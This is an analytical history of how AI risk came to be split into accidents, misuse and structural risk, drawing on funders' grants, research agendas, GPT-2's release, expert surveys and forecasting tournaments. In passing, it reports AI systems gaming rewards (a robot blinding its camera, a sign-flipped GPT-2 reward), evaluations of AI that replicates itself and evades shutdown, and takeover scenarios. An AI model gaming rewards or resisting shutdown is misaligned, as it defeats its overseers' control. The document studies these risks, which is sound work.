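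The foundation also encountered "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether success would be good or bad, more often in governance than in technical alignment work. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might make AI safer, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower standards. Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its average value is 40 units, but an additional 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm would reduce that to 20. In the allocation model used earlier, halving the tractability of misuse work would change an even split into two-thirds for accidents, even if the funder's estimate of how likely each route is stayed the same.

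Karnofsky's belief about how large a catastrophe could be predicts the grants better than any belief about how it would come about. He had said the foundation would focus on risks large enough to be global catastrophes, and in 2020 it still chose governance projects by their likely effect on transformative AI. Within that limit, it funded work on both accidents and misuse as it found people able to do it.

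### Two research agendas

Researchers distinguished accidents from misuse more sharply than funders did in their grants. In June 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of AI systems. Within days Karnofsky had added a link to it in his statement. The paper used a cleaning robot as its example. If its designers reward the robot only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. While learning by trial and error, it may put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. When the robot cannot ask a person to check every action, it has to learn from occasional feedback which objects are rubbish and which belong to somebody.

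Each of these problems had a counterpart in existing machine-learning research, so a doctoral student could begin work on one without accepting Bostrom's whole argument about superintelligence. That made the agenda attractive to universities and to Open Philanthropy, which hoped to recruit from them. Three of the agenda's six authors, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, advised the foundation and contributed to its belief that accident research was tractable. Steinhardt later received a grant for closely related work.

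*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned the abuse of AI only in a list of related problems outside its main subject. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors addressed it in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They considered attacks on computers (such as automated phishing tailored to each victim), on people and property (such as swarms of drones), and on politics (such as fake video and mass surveillance). AI could make existing attacks cheaper and allow new ones. It could also let attackers act from farther away and with less risk of being identified, so people who would otherwise hold back might attack.

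Their remedies came from other fields with dual-use research. They suggested that developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, report flaws privately before publishing them, and consider whether some research is too dangerous to release in full. Most of this advice was about security and publication, whereas *Concrete Problems* dealt mostly with how to train a system.

Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote both documents. For them at least, working on accidents and on misuse did not require opposing beliefs about how a catastrophe would happen. The agendas were separate because the problems required different expertise and different readers. Once a research community had formed around each agenda, though, a newcomer could easily mistake the division of labour for a disagreement.

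### GPT-2

OpenAI soon faced a decision of the kind the malicious-use report had described. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English for several paragraphs. Citing concerns about malicious applications, it released only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full model. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then, and Jack Clark, its policy director, had also co-written the report.

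The decision would have been surprising from the OpenAI of 2015, but its founders had privately agreed in 2016 to become less open over time. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because preventing misuse or accidents might require keeping some breakthroughs secret. In 2017 Dewey predicted that OpenAI would not release something it expected to have terrible consequences just because it had promised to be open. He added that fear of misuse could be a reason for or against openness, depending on whether someone worried more about a powerful group or a lone attacker.

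OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. It reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its detector could identify text from the full model about 95% of the time. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt and complained that it kept academics from studying the model. The delay also gave limited protection, since two recent Brown University graduates said in August that they had reproduced the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing.

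Fear of misuse probably affected how OpenAI released the model. OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, might have withheld the model for commercial reasons and called it caution, but that explanation is less convincing because it eventually gave the full model away. The misuse OpenAI feared was fraud and propaganda, which are far less severe than the catastrophes in Karnofsky's statement, and the decision concerned the timing of a publication more than the direction of OpenAI's safety research.

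That research was itself producing small accidents, so in 2019 OpenAI was dealing with both accidents and misuse in GPT-2. In September, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described training a version of the model on human ratings, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people had rated worst. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

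### Disputes over the categories

Three days before the GPT-2 announcement, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk. By then they could describe this division as the prevailing approach in the field. They objected partly to the remedies it brings to mind. Someone thinking about misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or deny them access, while someone thinking about accidents asks how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both assume that changing one party's behaviour would greatly reduce the danger, but in many situations it would hardly reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

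Military AI is one of their examples. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents, but he expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. Better engineering would help, but a country that alone refused such weapons might fall behind. The GPT-2 case can be read the same way, since OpenAI's restraint could delay others only until somebody else built the model.

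Karnofsky noted that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions, but he treated this competition as a factor that makes accidents worse. His reasons for ranking "other risks" lower fit unemployment much better than they fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example. A state that fears losing its deterrent might escalate within hours, and the result could be a global catastrophe. A funder that classed every indirect harm as "other" could dismiss the nuclear risk for reasons that don't apply to it.

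Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the field, and more effort to go into international norms and institutions. Open Philanthropy had already funded this kind of work without a third category alongside accidents and misuse. It supported Dafoe's research at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018 under the heading of governance.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, attacked the division more fiercely in January 2023. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argued that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, as with climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. He thought that calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable and understates developers' responsibility, while calling it misuse implies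 that someone intended it.

Several commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* challenged Krueger's reading of the word "accident". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said he associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah of DeepMind pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it implies that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but still thought that talk of accidents encourages people to ask developers to be more careful and to overlook the incentives that make them careless. Another commenter noted that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island "accident" had assigned plenty of blame.

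Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended the distinction because he needs words to separate an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that any warning about AI is about deliberate killing, however often he says otherwise. Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed classifying disasters by outcome. If a would-be dictator builds an AI and fails to align it, the disaster would count as an accident, because the dictator's plans no longer affect what happens.

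Byrnes also gave one of the best arguments against a strict two-way division. Suppose two countries at war each tell an AI to win, both systems do as their generals ask, and together they kill everyone. Neither system has malfunctioned, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor. He and Krueger agreed that accident and misuse do not cover all the possibilities, which is a more modest conclusion than the post's title suggests. The categories can still be useful for finding remedies, even when they explain causes poorly. One commenter drew a comparison with guns, where better safety procedures prevent accidental shootings, laws and security help prevent school shootings, and diplomacy prevents wars.

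Besides arguing about words, Krueger and Byrnes disagreed about what people should work on, and this disagreement was more about which approach was feasible than about the route to catastrophe. Byrnes thought researchers should make as much progress as they could on a technical plan for building AI safely, because he did not expect anyone to prevent its development forever. Krueger considered such a plan incredibly ambitious. He thought governments and companies would find it significantly easier to agree never to build artificial general intelligence than to agree to wait until it was safe.

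Where people draw the boundary of AI safety may also affect what they fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that such boundaries influence what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They criticise reserving "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems, and would include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, whether from bias, loss of privacy or loss of control. They point out that a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely that its training text contained both. Under the narrow definition, if two teams ran similar experiments, a team's work would count as safety research only if it mentioned future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe.

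Harding and Kirk-Giannini support this mainly with conceptual argument and examples of how researchers use the term, so they do not show how much funding a different definition would redirect. Their comparison also favours their own side, because they imagine a field that has the broad definition and chooses projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. A field could adopt that definition and still choose badly. Karnofsky gave reasons for ranking gradual social harms lower, rather than excluding them automatically, and said that the ranking could easily change as the foundation learned more.

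Still, the definitions they quote set a narrower boundary than the one they attack. *Concrete Problems* and CSET both described the subject of AI safety as unintended behaviour in AI systems. A donor who asked for "AI safety" proposals under that definition would hear mainly from people working on accidents, whatever the donor believed about misuse.

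## Why researchers disagree about the route to catastrophe, 2020–2025

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance about which route to catastrophe they thought most likely. They wrote to 135 people, many of them at organisations such as MIRI, CSET, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. They then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had led to it.

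Three of the scenarios describe misalignment. In "Superintelligence", named after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. In one, many systems accidentally learn to seek influence during training and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future. The remaining scenarios are intentional misuse and a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The war scenario is partly structural because people use the weapons on purpose but may not intend the catastrophe.

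Few researchers considered the routes about equally likely, although the median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Medians can be similar even when individuals strongly favour different scenarios. If three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%.

The real answers were less extreme but partly followed this pattern. For every scenario, at least one respondent put the probability at 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, so they disagreed a good deal without being completely polarised. A quarter gave "Superintelligence"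 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. In the allocation model used earlier, with equal tractability and no other funders, estimates of 5% and 20% would give that scenario $5M and $20M of a $100M budget, respectively.

Respondents were not very sure of these views. On a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die), their median self-rated confidence was 2. Someone that unsure has good reason to spread money over several routes. Funders who favored "Other" would also have struggled to find anyone to fund, because most of the scenarios in that category had no public write-up.

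Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", though they may still have believed Bostrom's argument. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and because the shares must add up to 100%, assigning a share to a new scenario means giving less to an old one.

When a reader asked whether people who gave a high probability to one misalignment scenario also tended to give high probabilities to the others, the survey's organisers found only weak correlations. A field divided into an accident camp and a misuse camp should have produced stronger ones. The organisers had told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which might have hidden stronger correlations. They published only abbreviated results, without a breakdown by employer or research area, so nobody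 can use them to check whether respondents' beliefs matched their own research.

### Whether and how

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked how a catastrophe would happen. Most later studies collected estimates of how likely one was, and these give little direct information about routes.

Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is can lead to disagreement about the route, because many reasons for doubting the danger apply to only one route. Suppose two researchers both see a 1% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, but one sees a 19% chance from misalignment and the other 0.1%. Their totals are about 20% and 1.1%. Misalignment accounts for 95% of the risk in the first case and 9% in the second, so the two would divide a safety budget very differently even though they agree about misuse. Similarly, someone who expects AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own should worry less overall,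 and a larger share of that worry should be about misuse. Research into why people disagree about the danger can therefore help explain why they disagree about the route, but only if their doubts lower the risk from one route more than the other, which hardly anyone has tested.

### Two attempts to change minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either domain experts or "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They completed four stages of forecasting and discussion about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters thought it much less likely. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,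 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments.

Perhaps the participants had not discussed AI enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person could not absorb those arguments in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project devoted to AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, described the project in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

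They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had recommended them. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

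| Group | Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small changes in participants' estimates had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate either, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the institute's summary partly disputed this, pointing out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first reason the concerned group had listed, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

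The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI-enabled dictatorship over a populous and prosperous world would not count. The estimates therefore leave out much of the risk of humans using AI to take over, and someone who feared that route most could have qualified as a sceptic.

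#### The search for cruxes

The organisers asked participants for questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, mostly questions that could be answered by 2030. They judged each question partly by how much its answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. To calculate this, they averaged the gaps that would remain after each possible answer, weighted by how likely participants thought each answer was.

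One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If one did, the sceptics would worry more. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would not have produced them. Either answer should bring the groups slightly closer. For the median pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

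A question can matter a great deal to one person without narrowing a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. At least half the participants in each group had a question about this informative or better, but the questions mostly differed between the groups. The concerned participants' most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

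These preferences suggest that overall worry and research priorities may be linked. A person whose estimate depends on how hard alignment is has a reason to fund alignment research, which could show how hard it is. A person who is waiting for a demonstration has more reason to fund testing, which can reveal misaligned behaviour as well as abilities that a human attacker could use. However, the participants were making forecasts and had no research money to allocate.

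#### What the groups disagreed about

The two groups gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive, so the gap between them mainly had other causes. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people mentally in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities before it could do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

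Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, and the sceptics' was 30%. The list combined misalignment, accidents and misuse, so the groups could give similar totals while expecting different routes. Forecasting Research Institute staff noted that people within each group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely, and proposed studying whether such differences affected forecasts.

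The disagreement also concerned what counts as evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving less intelligent ones to extinction. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Bostrom's argument for loss of control is one example. Historical analogies are easier to find for misuse, because people have often used new technology to kill large numbers of other people. The sceptics' preference for precedent might therefore lead them to consider misuse a more likely route than misalignment, but the project didn't test that.

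Readers of the institute's summary argued over whether this difference in method was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that it would be special pleading for the concerned group to trust long arguments only when they were about AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. The response was that this might explain why the argument was long without making it more reliable, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a fair reason to be cautious about any detailed account of an AI catastrophe, whether it begins with a misaligned system or a terrorist, but it doesn't show how cautious to be.

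Many sceptics still thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response. On that view, the groups could have supported similar safety spending despite a gap of about 20 percentage points between their estimates, and their disagreement would have mattered less than where the money should go.

### The forecasts against later progress

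By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including several about AI. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This table, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
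|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the results give little reason to trust the experts more about extinction. Both groups had expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued existing trends. Expecting little change worked well enough on most subjects but badly on AI benchmarks.

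Forecasting accuracy also had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The least and most accurate quarters of participants did not differ consistently in their views about the dangers by 2100. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to trust. These results concern participants in the 2022 tournament, so they do not show which side won the argument in 2023. The benchmarks also don't favor either route, because a system that is unexpectedly good at mathematics may be more dangerous both in a criminal's hands and if its goals are wrong. Faster progress may shorten someone's timelines without giving them a reason to move money from work on one route to work on the other.

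More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### How wording changes the answer

Some of the differences between estimates come from how researchers ask for them. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The organisers then showed the same sample some comparison probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. When people then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

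The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee thought the effect probably mattered less for tournament participants, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the participants did not take the same test. The employee added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very unlikely events.

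Even experts' answers depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts, which received one of the 2015 grants, has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better than people and, in another version of the question, when machines will be able to fill every occupation. Researchers gave much later dates for occupations, which surprised the survey's organisers, because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks and the dates should be similar.

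Questions about routes involve larger probabilities than questions about extinction, so a format like "1 in X" should matter less. But the answers can depend on how finely the organisers divide the possibilities, because people asked to spread 100% over a list tend towards equal shares. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered six options, three of them about misalignment, so an equal split would have given misalignment 50%. The median respondent's total for those three was also 50%, though this may be a coincidence, since most respondents were far from giving equal shares. But if the survey had offered separate options for a terrorist, a government and a company misusing AI, and only one for misalignment, the same people might well have looked more worried about misuse.

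Survey results can be misreported even when the question is clear. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first described the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid" will answer 30% however confident they are in that expectation. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of victory. Readers objected, and by December the institute had corrected its wording.

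#### Extinction without a mechanism

AI Impacts published its largest survey in January 2024, with answers from 2,778 researchers. Half of them thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, had declined to take part. He thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and wanted a careful analysis of particular risks instead of a poll about how much to worry.

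Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. She said at least one survey should ask about it, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Some people suspected bias because supporters of effective altruism had funded AI Impacts. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

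Her reply is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer van Erven's complaint, which matters more to funders. To choose between kinds of work, they would need estimates for each route, or experts' direct views on what to fund, which later surveys collected.

Scientific American also reported a criticism from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people from AI conferences, but she pointed out that it had omitted the leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences work more on discrimination, privacy and corporate conduct. Leaving them out could change the balance of opinion about routes to catastrophe even if it barely changed the average level of concern.

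### Communities and beliefs

If eight weeks of argument hardly change people's minds, other influences may matter more. For both groups in the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their views on AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues, who organised the collaboration, offer two explanations. People may want to agree with their peers, or they may reason that colleagues whose judgement they trust would change their minds only in response to important new evidence. The organisers think the second explanation is more likely, but they had no way to separate the two.

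Expert surveys are harder to interpret when respondents defer to their peers. If 50 researchers have each examined the case for misalignment and find it persuasive, their agreement is strong evidence. It is weaker evidence if only five have examined the case and the other 45 trust those five, but the survey result is the same. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking safety researchers to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. The rule in the 2020 survey about skipping unfamiliar scenarios had a similar effect. Neither instruction can remove opinions that researchers absorbed from colleagues years earlier and now regard as their own.

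Personality may also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, answered emails more readily and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggested they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. The study had only 22 participants, recruited in different ways, so these are ideas for future research. One reader raised the question of motive, arguing that people working on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster who raised an estimate from 0.1% to 2% would lose very little.

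#### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind different levels of concern. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 and their familiarity with several technical terms.

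Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These beliefs closely match the reasons for accepting or rejecting misalignment as a route to catastrophe. Someone who saw AI as a tool could still be very worried about how people will use it.

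Field did not directly ask respondents which routes to catastrophe they found plausible, and their responses to his statements don't show it. Someone might agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" because they doubt every route, or because they think people talk too much about rogue systems and too little about malicious governments. The optional comments include both kinds of answer. One respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the top misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms, such as rising inequality. While 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

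The different professions gave different answers:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

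The safety researchers' answers stand out, but the survey included at most ten of them. Every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered these questions. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that paid for the survey. They also expected AGI sooner than the other respondents did, so their timelines could explain a difference in the work they favour as easily as their view of the route to catastrophe could.

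The table shows little sign that working for a company affected respondents' views. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as commercial interests might lead them to do, but slightly less inclined to trust the off switch. With fewer than 20 people in the industry group, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The survey also grouped all industry respondents together, so it cannot be used to compare companies that advertise their concern about safety with those that do not.

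Field attributes scepticism mainly to unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents were fairly or very familiar with "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's claim about intermediate goals. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about the problem have more reason to read about it. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than others about some standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that unfamiliarity explains their alarm.

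In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about a way of blocking malicious uses of AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the different passages had similar effects. This counts against the idea that people are sceptical only because they haven't heard the argument, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of that idea.

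#### Selection and influence

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how that education can last much longer. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

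Their paper opens with an imagined student who wants to use a computer science degree ethically, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from the same forums on how to make the models safer. At each step the community supplies arguments, advice and colleagues. The order in which the student encounters ideas may affect which routes to catastrophe they believe in, as well as how concerned they are, because they read Bostrom's accident scenario before choosing a career and may come across biosecurity much later, if at all.

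Safety researchers' separation from other researchers could strengthen this effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, which spared them some of academia's problems but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. An outsider who could point out a neglected route to catastrophe may never read the forum where these researchers discuss the subject.

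Ahmed and colleagues identify ways a community could shape beliefs, but do not measure how much it does. They studied one community in depth and did not compare it with others, such as AI ethics researchers. In the 2020 survey, more than two-thirds of respondents had become less inclined to expect the scenario most associated with Bostrom's book, which gives some reason to doubt that the community simply passes on the views in its founding texts. These respondents may have been thinking independently or following their colleagues towards newer scenarios.

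A correlation between people's group and their beliefs does not show whether they joined because of their beliefs or changed their beliefs after joining. Suppose a survey finds that 80% of alignment researchers and 30% of other machine-learning researchers expect misalignment to be the main route to catastrophe. The alignment researchers might all have held their present views before they applied, with people worried about misalignment more likely to choose that career. Or only 30% of them might have held this view when they started, with another 50% adopting it on the job. The survey results would be the same in either case. Field's comparison between professions has this problem, as would any comparison between staff at different AI companies.

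The experiments on persuasion slightly favour selection, since neither a short text nor weeks of debate changed people's views much. But the debates were with opponents, many of them strangers, while the influence that Ahmed and colleagues describe comes from friends and coworkers over several years. A better test would follow applicants to an AI safety training programme for a few years and compare those who got in with those who only just missed a place, since the two groups wanted the same career and had similar abilities. If those who got in moved towards their mentors' views and the others did not, influence would be the better explanation.

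In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy, whose head had worried about an "echo chamber" in 2016, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking about AI. The two first prizes went to essays that challenged common assumptions among people worried about AI. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and the other that human evolution provides no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment. But the contest covered two specific questions: how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Entrants could argue that the foundation had exaggerated the risk of an accident, but it did not ask them whether misuse was the more likely route.

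## What AI developers wrote down and what they researched, 2021–2026

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published enough about their safety work for outsiders to compare what they fear, the rules they set themselves and the research they do. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies sell access to language models and recruit from the same small pool of researchers. Commercial pressure alone is therefore unlikely to explain why their safety work differs, and any similarities may have little to do with what each company says it fears.

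### What the companies said they feared

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic gave two reasons to worry. One was that people may be unable to supervise systems more capable than themselves, just as a novice at chess cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The other was that rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between countries, and push competing developers to take less care. The first is a misalignment risk and the second is a structural risk. Anthropic mentioned intentional misuse mainly as a risk that would remain if alignment turned out to be easy.

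Anthropic did not say how likely it thought each route was, and organised its plans around how hard alignment might be. If existing training methods are nearly sufficient, the main dangers are misuse and social disruption, and Anthropic might shift its efforts towards helping policymakers. If alignment is hard but possible, a large research effort could prevent a catastrophe. If it is impossible, researchers can help most by proving it, so that governments and companies stop development. Anthropic spread its research across these possibilities but aimed mostly at the middle one, where it expected extra work to make the most difference. Karnofsky had reasoned similarly in 2016. Because this argument is about tractability, someone who considered misuse the more likely route could accept it.

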